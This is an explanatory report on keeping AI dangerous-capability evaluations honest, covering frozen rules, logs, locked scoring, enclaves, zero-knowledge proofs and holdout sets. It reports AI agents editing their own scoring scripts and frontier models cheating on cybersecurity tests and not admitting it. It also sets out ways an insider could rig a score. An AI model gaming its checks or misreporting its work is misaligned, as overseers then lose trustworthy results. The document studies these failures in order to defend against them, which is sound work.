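A hash doesn't show when a file was written. An insider who already knows the score could rewrite the rule, hash the new version and backdate it. A timestamping service prevents this by adding the current time to the hash it receives and signing both with its own cryptographic key. The signature shows that the file existed by that time, but not that the evaluation was run afterward. To show that, the team could shuffle the tasks using a public random number announced the day after the freeze, such as a lottery draw. Nobody could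 have produced a log with that task order before the draw.

### What a reviewer would see at the fictional company

Suppose the company froze its original evaluation, its model then solved 52 tasks, and an insider tried to turn the failure into a pass.

| Alteration | What a reviewer would find |
|---|---|
| Deleting 16 solved tasks | 184 tasks and a different root hash |
| Rescoring 13 successes as failures | A scoring script that doesn't match its hash, while the frozen script still gives 52 |
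| Cutting ten attempts per task to one | A settings file that doesn't match its hash |
| Running the test ten times and reporting the lowest score | A plan for one run, but no sign of the other nine without job logs or computing bills |
| Testing a more cautious copy of the model | A mismatch, if the company also deposited a hash of the version due for release |
| Raising the limit to 30%, or adding a confidence interval | A deposited rule with a limit of 20% and no interval |
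| Reporting only the 120 network tasks | A plan that lists 200 tasks |

A mismatch doesn't prove misconduct, since the 16 tasks may really have been faulty. An engineer can also leave the frozen script untouched and run a different one, so proving which script ran requires evidence from the run itself, even when there is a match.

### What a matching hash can't establish

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a file, but the test in that file may still be useless. If the company had chosen and frozen 200 tasks far beyond any current model, even a dangerous model would fail the tasks and so pass the evaluation.

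The company could also deposit several versions of its rule, such as ones with limits of 20%, 25% and 30%, and later reveal only the one that suits the result. Whoever receives the deposits should therefore number them and tell reviewers how many there are.

An unofficial trial run before the freeze is the hardest problem to rule out. An engineer could test the model on Friday, see that it solves 26% of the tasks, set a limit of 30% over the weekend and freeze it on Monday. The hashes and timestamps would all be valid. Only evidence from outside the frozen files, such as job logs, could show that the Friday run happened.

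### Freezing early or late

An early freeze makes that trick harder. If the company fixes its limit before it has finished training the model, nobody can know the score, and there is less pressure from a launch date. But tasks written a year ahead may have leaked or become outdated by the time of the test, and better ways of eliciting the model's abilities may have appeared. The team will then need to make more corrections, and each one is an opportunity to weaken the test. A late freeze produces a test that suits the current model, but by then staff may have seen earlier versions at work and have a fair idea of how it will score.

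The parts of the record can be frozen at different times. The threshold and the required action depend on how much risk the company is willing to accept, so it can settle them before training ends. It can fix the tasks and scoring after the pilot, and the elicitation last. The team should treat that elicitation as a minimum. If someone finds better tools after the freeze, the team can run both versions and count the higher score. This can't hide a failure, because it can only raise a dangerous model's score.

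If the limit is set first, someone who knows that it is 20% could fill the test with harder tasks to keep a model's score below it. The pilot offers a check on this, because the previous model should score about the same on the new tasks as on the old ones. A sharp drop would mean that the new tasks had made the limit harder to exceed.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have far more experience with freezing evaluations than AI researchers do. Investigators in a clinical trial usually judge the treatment by one main measure, called the primary outcome, and several secondary outcomes. If they can choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, they can pick whichever measure happened to improve. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators declare their outcomes in advance.

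*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

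Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, many more of these trials could have reported success. The earlier investigators had that freedom, and seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't identify a primary outcome.

The comparison suggests that registration caused the drop but can't prove it, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration and date coincide completely in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. They point out that routine care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and that the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They found little evidence that later trials tested treatments against stronger alternatives, because the share that used a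 placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after).

Their tables suggest another explanation. Ten of the 17 successful early trials measured outcomes such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries. Of the 25 later trials, 21 counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, which are generally harder to improve. Registering a trial before publication is also a much weaker safeguard than freezing its evaluation before the first result. Eighteen of the later trials were first funded in the 1990s, so some investigators may have registered years after their trial began.

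### Outcomes that changed despite registration

A registry entry is useful only if someone compares it with the published report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for each trial's plan as it stood before the trial began and checked every outcome against the published report. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the investigators had disclosed the change.

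Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The investigators had specified 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes in advance, and 19 of the primary and 367 of the secondary ones appeared nowhere in the published reports. The reports also contained 365 new outcomes that the investigators hadn't declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. (Other publications give slightly different totals. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites 354 missing outcomes and 357 silently added ones for the same project.)

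Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* together received 31 letters and rejected them all. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to allow changes, but the reporting guideline the team applied already allows them if investigators disclose them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

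The project shows that preregistration has to be enforced. Even an AI company that deposits a valid hash needs someone whose job is to open the frozen record, compare it with the report and delay the release if they differ. The project doesn't show why outcomes disappeared. Its letters didn't address motive, and an investigator may drop a measure simply to save space. The team also found an example of multiple registration, a trial with three different sets of outcomes from the same period in two registries and a protocol.

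### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military tested a new doctrine in a war game, and the organisers changed the rules after the side using the doctrine suffered a heavy defeat. The doctrine, called "rapid decisive operations", was a concept for how American forces should fight later that decade. More than 13,500 personnel took part, some in live exercises and some in computer simulations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 final report*. Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) put the cost at $250 million.

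A Blue force represented the United States, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing Red force. Six days before the start, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised reporters "free play" and said the opposing force "has the ability to win here" (quoted in Fabius Maximus, *Recommended reading*, 2008).

Red struck first and sank the Blue fleet. The organisers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He wrote that the organisers had calculated the losses by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

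Some restrictions on Red, including a ban on major attacks at night, were in place before the exercise started. The organisers rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again on 29 July. Under the last version, only Blue could start a land battle at night. From 29 July, the exercise director also bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to his staff, who had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. On 5 August, the organisers told Red to script a surrender on two of four disputed islands, because Blue lacked the forces to take all four. Van Riper concluded that after 29 July the game could no longer test the doctrine against an enemy able to think and win.

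Kernan answered Van Riper at a press briefing, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, and he regretted using the term "free play". But he said the event was an experiment with practical limits, and that Van Riper had judged it as an ordinary exercise. Live troops and equipment were available only briefly, and the large transport aircraft for 36 hours. He also said the sinking was partly an accident of the simulation. The real ships had to stay in permitted training lanes close to shore, so the software placed the simulated ships there too, within easy reach of Red. Technicians had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

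His account of the sinking is a good reason to distrust that result. Van Riper's side had also found a modelling fault, and when its expert recalculated the losses, they fell by only one ship. According to Kernan, the command then put forward only two of the four main concepts and held back the other two for more work, which also counts against the charge of outright rigging. But the faulty ship positions would justify restarting the game with the ships in the right place, not scripting a surrender.

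The dispute over chemical weapons shows why organisers should record the reason for a change when they make it. On 29 July, the director told Van Riper that using them didn't fit the character he was playing. On 1 August, the organisers told his staff that Blue's response would be too highly classified for the exercise. In September, Kernan explained that real commanders would have waited for the chemicals to clear, and that the aircraft schedule left no time to wait. All three reasons may be true, but nobody can now tell which one led to the decision.

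The organisers had also never defined failure. Van Riper's report quotes the analysis plan, which counted "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the doctrine as success. A frozen plan would have listed the limits on aircraft and troops, defined what counted as a Blue defeat, and specified what to do if Blue lost early. The organisers could then have recorded the defeat, restarted the game and reported the two rounds separately.

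### AI protocols that commit to rules first

In 2026, several AI researchers published evaluations whose decision rules they had written down before reading the results. None of these research studies governed a company's decision to release a model.

In their study of scoring rules, Lu and colleagues kept a public record of their plan, including 147 timestamped amendments. They reported the predictions that failed and labelled their method for combining scoring rules as added after the freeze, so readers can give it less weight. The number of amendments suggests that complicated evaluations seldom go unchanged.

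Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, designed a stricter protocol for checking whether an AI agent has discovered something. It tests whether fresh agents could reach the same score without the first agent's experimental results. Before the original run, the team must register the task, the model, the tools, the budget, the rules for stopping and selecting results, and the statistical analysis. In their tests on two real datasets, none of 96 fresh attempts reached the target score on either one. The chance of success could still be above zero, so they calculated an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of attempts and α is the accepted risk of error. With 96 attempts and a risk of 1%, the limit is 4.68%, just under the 5% threshold they had set in advance.

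As with repeated runs of a safety test, the calculation holds only if the team doesn't repeat the audit until it gets a clean one. If fresh agents really succeeded 5% of the time, a single audit would show no successes about 0.7% of the time, but at least one of ten audits would show none about 7% of the time. Ning and colleagues therefore divide a fixed allowance for error among the audits in advance, and every audit a team starts uses up its share, even if the team abandons it. This rule is useful for safety tests too, because it removes the benefit of hiding bad runs, provided someone can see every run the team starts.

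For that purpose, the protocol assumes that the team making a claim may be manipulating the evaluation. An independent authority holds the sealed test and secures the records before the run begins. The published audits lacked this protection. Ning and colleagues collected and checked the records themselves, and they state that no formal certificate was issued.

Bronder's study of the text adventure shows how ordinary software records can partly establish the order of events. Bronder drafted the rules for the first series while it was running, but before reading any of the games. For the second series, Bronder saved the rules 18 seconds before the main run started. The log of that run identifies the exact version of the code and rules used, and includes a marker showing that the files had no unsaved changes. In a smaller companion run, the marker showed unsaved changes, which Bronder disclosed.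 The third series followed a fuller procedure, which included an independent audit by separate AI sessions before Bronder approved the rules.

Bronder published SHA-256 hashes of the logs but postponed outside timestamps until the next series. Bronder argues that forging the sequence would require fabricating hours of detailed logs. That is a fair defence against someone who rewrites the rules after the only run, but it wouldn't stop someone who did a private run first, chose rules to suit the results, saved them, and then ran everything again.

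## Checking that the frozen test is the one that was run

Matching hashes don't show what the fictional company's engineer ran. The engineer may have used a different scoring script, told the model in its prompt to refuse hacking tasks, tested an older and weaker model, or left bad runs out of the report.

Five checks can narrow this gap. Any company can already keep complete logs, score on a separate machine and let a second party repeat the run. Running the test inside protected hardware is possible but new for commercial models. Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust but are still far too slow for a large language model.

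### Run logs

A run log should let an outsider identify which software and settings produced each score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the software and hardware, the rule that extracts an answer from the model's text, the scoring rule and any exclusions. Staff should start the log when the run starts, because if they create it only after seeing the result, they can choose which runs to log. They should finish the log by adding hashes of the outputs.

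The software behind *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) wrote a log entry before and after every call to a model, recording the full request and response, their hashes and the number of retries. An interrupted run could resume only if its log matched the beginning of the frozen plan. Because the first entry was written before the call, the log included even calls that crashed or that someone cut short.

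Reviewers should count every run that started, including those that produced no result. Ning and colleagues keep every started attempt in the record, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures, and lock each output before anyone sees its score. Suppose the fictional company ran its test three times, got 52, 47 and 39, and reported the 39. If the engineer dismissed the first two runs as infrastructure failures, a reviewer could check that claim against the logs and find 200 completed tasks in each run.

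Each entry can include the hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain. If someone later deletes an entry, anyone who rebuilds the chain will get a different final hash from the one the company deposited. But the chain can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a scaffold write false records of its own runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

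Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding tasks, rejects some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. In one part of the study, this left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. Careful reading wasn't much help in finding alterations. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones.

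A second log worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between scaffold and model from outside the scaffold, then compared the two logs. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The method depends on nobody controlling both logs. A company that tests its own model owns both the scaffold and the servers, so it should send a copy of the server log to an outsider while the test is running.

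Complete logs also help explain a low score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team found refusals and faulty tool use in some of them.

### Locked scoring

With locked scoring, the model's outputs go to a machine that neither the model nor the team being judged can write to, and a clean copy of the frozen script scores them there. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) used this design for engineering tasks that last 4 to 18 hours. When an AI agent submits its work, the system freezes only the files the agent was asked to deliver. A separate, offline program then scores those files without any of the software the agent installed during the task.

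Before accepting a task, the team also tested whether agents could cheat its scoring by telling them to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering. In some trials, it gave them the scorer's source code. After the main experiment, the team audited all 2,912 attempts and gave zero to those in which a model had intentionally cheated and the cheat had reached the graded files, which changed eight scores.

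A company shouldn't copy that last rule for a test of dangerous abilities, where a zero counts in the model's favour. Staff at the fictional company could get a pass by labelling 13 of the 52 successes as cheating. The frozen rules should define cheating and require staff to either rerun the affected tasks or report the score with and without those successes.

### AI agents that write and run test code

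An AI agent that maintains evaluation code can alter a score without intending to deceive anyone, because editing the scorer may be the most direct way to reach its assigned score.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often AI agents tamper with their own scoring in *RewardHackingAgents*. They asked agents to improve their scores on three machine-learning tasks (predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences). The instructions didn't suggest tampering, but the scoring script was in a folder the agents could edit. The agents altered the scoring in about half of the runs, and the reported scores tended to exceed the true ones. When a clean copy of the script outside the folder computed the score, the share of compromised runs fell to zero.

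The lock increased the median running time by about 25–31%. In control runs where the agent made no edits, the full set of protections added only about 2%. In a separate set of scripted attacks, locking the scorer kept the attacking program from changing it but not from reading the test data during training. Stopping both attacks required both locking the scorer and blocking access to that data.

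The 50% rate is a poor guide to other agents. The study used two open models, one of them very small, and counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The runs were also split equally between two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

Government testers have found cheating in more capable models too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it analysed attempted to cheat in some cybersecurity tests. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Hamin and Edelman searched old test transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, and found successful cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of them, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating.

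An agent's report of its own work is therefore no substitute for an independent log. Agents need the same limits as staff. They shouldn't be able to write to frozen files or approve their own edits, and each should have its own user account so that the log shows which agent made a change.

### Repeating the run

A second party can expose a substituted script, altered settings or invented outputs by running the frozen test again and comparing the results, but the two results will seldom match exactly. When Yadav (2026), in *MemStrata*, resent identical requests to a model with the same random seed, 1.5–2.3% of the right-or-wrong labels changed. On a 200-task test, that would be three to five tasks. Long hacking tasks would probably vary more, since a small early difference can change everything the model does afterward.

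Variation of that size wouldn't account for the fictional model's score of 52, but a model that solved 39 tasks in the first run might solve 41 in the second. The frozen plan should specify how large a difference is acceptable and what happens if only one run passes. The safest rule is to count the higher score.

Disagreement between runs doesn't prove tampering. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* used language models as observers through shared online services. The execution records showed no defects, but the measurements still missed the reliability threshold fixed in advance.

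Repeating a test also checks only the steps that the second party can carry out. Yadav published signed copies of the exact requests sent to the model but kept the software that prepared them private, so outsiders can repeat only the later steps. Anyone who uses a model through a company's online service also has to trust the company about which model is answering because, as Yadav notes, requesting a model by name doesn't prove which version the provider ran.

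### Attested execution

Attested execution can prove that the frozen test is the one that was run. It uses an enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts its memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. The chip derives a key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and uses that key to sign statements, called attestations, about the software it is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a company and an auditor who don't trust each other:

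1. The enclave starts from publicly known software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs the key together with a hash of the software.
2. The company and the auditor check the signature and the hash before they send anything.
3. The company sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test and scoring code.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes what it has received, then runs the test.
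5. The chip signs a statement containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

At the fictional company, the final statement would establish that a model with a certain hash solved 52 of 200 tasks on a test with a certain hash. A reviewer could compare the test's hash with that of the frozen test, and the model's hash with that of the model due for release. Schnabl and colleagues also describe an enclave for serving users that loads only the audited model. That would prevent a company from testing a cautious copy of its model and releasing a different one.

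*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for anyone who relies on an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the software's hash must match an approved version, and the attestation must contain a fresh number supplied by the checker, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Bicakci stresses that attestation shows the approved model and rules processed the unaltered input, but does not show that the judgment was good.

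A software hash is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know what the software does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) therefore requires the software to be built from public source code so that anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. The chip's lowest layers of software remain closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those. They also have to trust it to protect its signing keys.

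Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on chips from several manufacturers, so that each reader can decide which one to trust. But a flaw in any one of those chips could leak the model or the test.

Attestation doesn't fully solve the problem of hidden runs either. Trask and colleagues note that whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, and a company could do that when a test was going badly. In Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, the enclave publishes its first attestation at startup, so a reviewer could look for runs that started but never produced a result. But a company that wrote the test itself could easily run a private trial on an ordinary computer, and this check wouldn't reveal it.

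Schnabl and colleagues ran a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in an Amazon enclave that used ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run such models. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The paper reports that this cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but its price table implies about 48 times as much ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12). The 21.7 figure matches the cost of using the same kind of processor without an enclave, which was $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the increase.

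The team also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU, though the two setups also differed in context size. In a test of dangerous abilities, a similar drop could let the compressed model pass when the full version would fail.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Trask and colleagues used one to evaluate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on part of a private benchmark from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. They believe this was the first such test to protect both a frontier-class model and a closed benchmark belonging to different organisations. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the protection depended on the chip makers not colluding with Google.

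Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 article on NVIDIA's website. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two other models on the same type of GPU and found a clear delay for users and lower throughput. The size of these effects depended on the model, so a company should measure them on its own model.

The largest models need many GPUs at once, and Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that enclaves didn't support this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that regulators could use attestation to confirm that a company ran a particular safety evaluation and got a particular result. But it concludes that the technology needs more research and development before regulators can depend on it for AI chips.

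### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Here the secret is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used a type of proof that is short and quick to check:

1. Software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that all hold only if the model ran correctly.
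2. A setup step produces a large key for creating proofs and a small key for checking them.
3. The company runs the model on the test as usual and saves every input and output.
4. For each output, it creates a proof that weights with a given hash turn that input into that output.
5. Anyone with the small key can check the proofs and calculate the score. A further proof can cover the calculation of the score, so that the individual outputs stay private.

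The method doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but it does depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and an honest setup. The setup uses random secrets that would undermine the proofs if anyone kept them all. To prevent this, many people each contribute a share, and the setup is secure as long as at least one of them destroys theirs.

A company can still cheat in some ways even when its proof is valid. South and colleagues point out that it could tune a model to the test and then give a valid proof of the score. It could also prove the result of one run and not disclose the others. If a user later challenges one of the model's answers, a proof shows that the company has a model that could have produced the answer, but doesn't show that this model produced it.

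The costs rise steeply with the size of the model, as these measurements by South and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Older type of text model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Tiny language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

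For a language model, one output is a single token. Proving a 1,000-token answer from nanoGPT one token at a time would take about 32 days, although a company could split the work among many machines. Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 times as many parameters, and proving time is roughly proportional to the number of operations a model performs. Researchers have since developed faster systems, but in 2026 Bicakci still considered the method to require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

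Results from hacking tests would be even harder to prove. South and colleagues say that privately proving how a model's code performs is much harder than proving which words the model wrote, because the proof must also cover the code's execution. For the fictional company's 200 tasks, the proof would have to cover the servers under attack as well.

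## Building and using a holdout suite

Logs and attestations can show that a company ran its frozen test, but not how the model would do on tasks its developers had never seen. If the fictional company's developers had trained the model to refuse the 200 tasks, every hash would still match, but the low score would be misleading.

A holdout suite is a set of test items that a company keeps secret from the people who build and tune the model. The company can get a second verdict by applying the same threshold to these items as to the working set (the items staff can see). A large gap between the two scores can also reveal that the working-set score is distorted. The warning sign is a lower holdout score for a public leaderboard, but a higher one for a test of dangerous abilities.

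### Drawing and guarding the items

Suppose the company wrote 300 hazardous tasks plus a few spares, made 200 of them its working set and sealed the other 100. It would proceed as follows:

1. Staff check all the tasks for faults, then draw the 100 at random. They draw separately within each type, so that 60 sealed tasks involve breaking into networks and 40 involve software flaws, the same proportions as in the working set. If they wrote the sealed tasks later instead, a difference in scores might only reflect a difference in difficulty.
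2. The company gives the sealed tasks and their solutions to a custodian outside the development team, ideally someone who doesn't answer to anyone who needs the model to pass. The task writers already know the tasks, so they must not work on the model. The custodian deposits a hash of the tasks, as with any frozen file.
3. The company decides in advance how many times it may use the holdout, for instance three, and what each use is for.
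4. The custodian logs every use, including abandoned runs. The log gives the date, the model version, who asked for the run and what they learned from it.
5. The custodian retires any task that leaks and replaces it with a spare from the same pool.

The model should get the same tools and the same ten attempts on both sets. Otherwise a gap between the scores may come from differences in elicitation.

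### What 100 sealed tasks can detect

Suppose the model solves 26 of the 100 sealed tasks. After the engineer's 16 deletions, the score on the working set is 19.6% of 184 tasks. The gap between the two scores is 6.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 100 + 0.196 × 0.804 / 184) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 points. The gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, well below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so comparing the scores doesn't reveal the deletions. Even an unlimited supply of sealed tasks would raise the figure only to about 2.2, because the 184 working tasks have sampling error of their own.

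The second verdict is much more useful. A model that can solve 26% of such tasks has about a 93% chance of solving at least 20 of the 100 sealed ones and therefore failing. The engineer can't change that by editing the working set. But a small holdout produces more false alarms. A model that can solve only 15% of such tasks would fail the 200-task test about 3% of the time and the 100-task holdout about 11% of the time.

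The custodian can also use the holdout to check the engineer's reason for deleting the 16 tasks. If those tasks gave credit for empty answers, about eight of the 100 sealed tasks should too, since both sets came from one pool. Finding none would be good evidence against the engineer's account, because if the engineer's 16 were the only faulty tasks among the 300, the chance that none of them would be in the sealed set is about 1 in 800. But if the custodian finds eight such tasks and the model had solved all eight, the corrected holdout score is 18 out of 92, which is also 19.6%, and the correction looks sound.

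Detecting a distorted score from the gap alone takes a lot of items. Suppose a reviewer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% on the working set to 75% on the holdout, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of items needed in each set is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

Detecting a ten-point drop would take about 290 tasks. Few companies will write a thousand realistic hacking tasks, so for most, the second verdict is the main reason to have a holdout.

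### Why repeated use wears a holdout out

A holdout gives an unbiased score only if nobody has used it to shape the model. Once developers see a score, change the model and test again, they start to overfit, keeping changes that happen to suit those particular items.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used pure noise to show how reusing a holdout can inflate scores on it. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin toss. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout and about 50% on fresh data, even though the analyst had used the holdout only to check which attributes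 to keep.

Someone can also do this on purpose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on leaderboards for tests with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes the majority answer for each item. On average, the kept sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k sheets and n items, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). By a rough calculation, 400 random sheets would produce a score of about 57% on a 4,000-item test.

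The damage depends on how much information the custodian gives out. Dwork and colleagues prove that after k pass-or-fail answers, the risk of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times the risk for an untouched holdout. Ten answers could multiply it by about 1,000. Under a standard bound on sampling error, each further answer requires about 139 more items to keep the same guarantee that a score is accurate to within five points. These are worst cases; developers who aren't trying to exploit the holdout will do less harm. Still, the custodian should tell the development team only whether the model passed, and give the exact score to those who decide on release. After a failure, the custodian should seal a new set before anyone retests a modified model.

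Developers can also learn what kinds of task a custodian prefers. Truong and colleagues model a series of rounds in which an evaluator reveals some tasks each time. They prove an upper limit on the resulting harm that is proportional to r/(r + N), where r is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. If N is 1,000 and the evaluator reveals 50 tasks per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Revealing only ten per round would delay that point to 100 rounds but make each round's score about 2.2 times as noisy. Fresh tasks of the same kinds don't solve the problem in their model, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds.

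### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which participants submit many times. It publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. The organiser chooses a step size, such as five percentage points, and the program then works with error rates, where lower is better:

1. When a submission arrives, the program computes its error rate on the holdout.
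2. If that rate is lower than the best published rate by more than one step, the program rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the program publishes the old best rate again.

In a test of dangerous abilities, the company can count each solved task as an error. Suppose the company's first version solves 26% of the sealed tasks, which the Ladder publishes as 25%. The second solves 23%, but the Ladder publishes 25% again, so the developers can't tell whether their change helped. The third solves 18%, and the Ladder publishes 20%.

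With n items and k submissions, the figure published under the Ladder is very likely to be within (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best submission's true error rate, up to a constant factor. When an organiser publishes every exact score, this gap can grow in proportion to √(k/n). A hundredfold increase in submissions therefore makes the possible gap ten times as large on an ordinary leaderboard but adds little to it under the Ladder. No method can guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n).

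The step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares two submissions item by item and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference. When they attacked this version in a simulation with 4,000 scored items, its bias stayed small while the bias of an ordinary leaderboard grew quickly. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't distort a leaderboard that is already reliable.

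The guarantee covers only the best submission so far, which may not be the version the company plans to release. The custodian still has to test the final version and report its exact score. Participants with several accounts can also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A custodian should therefore treat all of a company's teams as one participant.

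### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout is for people who want to check a working set against a holdout again and again. It starts with a tolerated gap, such as four percentage points, and a budget of alarms:

1. Someone asks a question with a numerical answer, such as the share of tasks that a model version solves.
2. The program computes the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the tolerated gap, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the working-set answer.
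4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one alarm from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single item affects the answers, so they reveal little about individual items. Ignoring the noise, the gap between the trimmed score of 19.6% and the holdout score of 26% would trigger an alarm, and the program would return 26%. But with only 100 sealed tasks, four-point gaps would often arise by chance and use up the budget.

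Suppose someone asks m questions and the budget is B alarms. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until B of the working-set answers have been wrong by more than τ/2. For small budgets, the number of holdout items this requires is proportional to B × ln(m/β)/τ². Allowing an extra alarm therefore requires many more holdout items than allowing an extra question.

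The constants in the proof are far too large for safety tests. For 100 questions, ten alarms, a tolerance of ten points and a 5% risk of error, the proof requires about 14 million items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment with random labels, where 10,000 holdout items were enough to prevent the overfitting and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. A company with 100 sealed tasks can't rely on either algorithm's guarantee, but it can still give out as little information as possible and stop after a fixed number of alarms.

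### Hidden sets at MLCommons and ARC Prize

MLCommons built a much larger holdout for AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 1.0 has a practice set and a hidden set of 12,000 prompts each, both drawn at random from one pool. Developers can request the practice set, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons bases its grades on the hidden set. With 12,000 prompts in each set, comparing scores on the two could detect a drop from 80% to about 78.5%.

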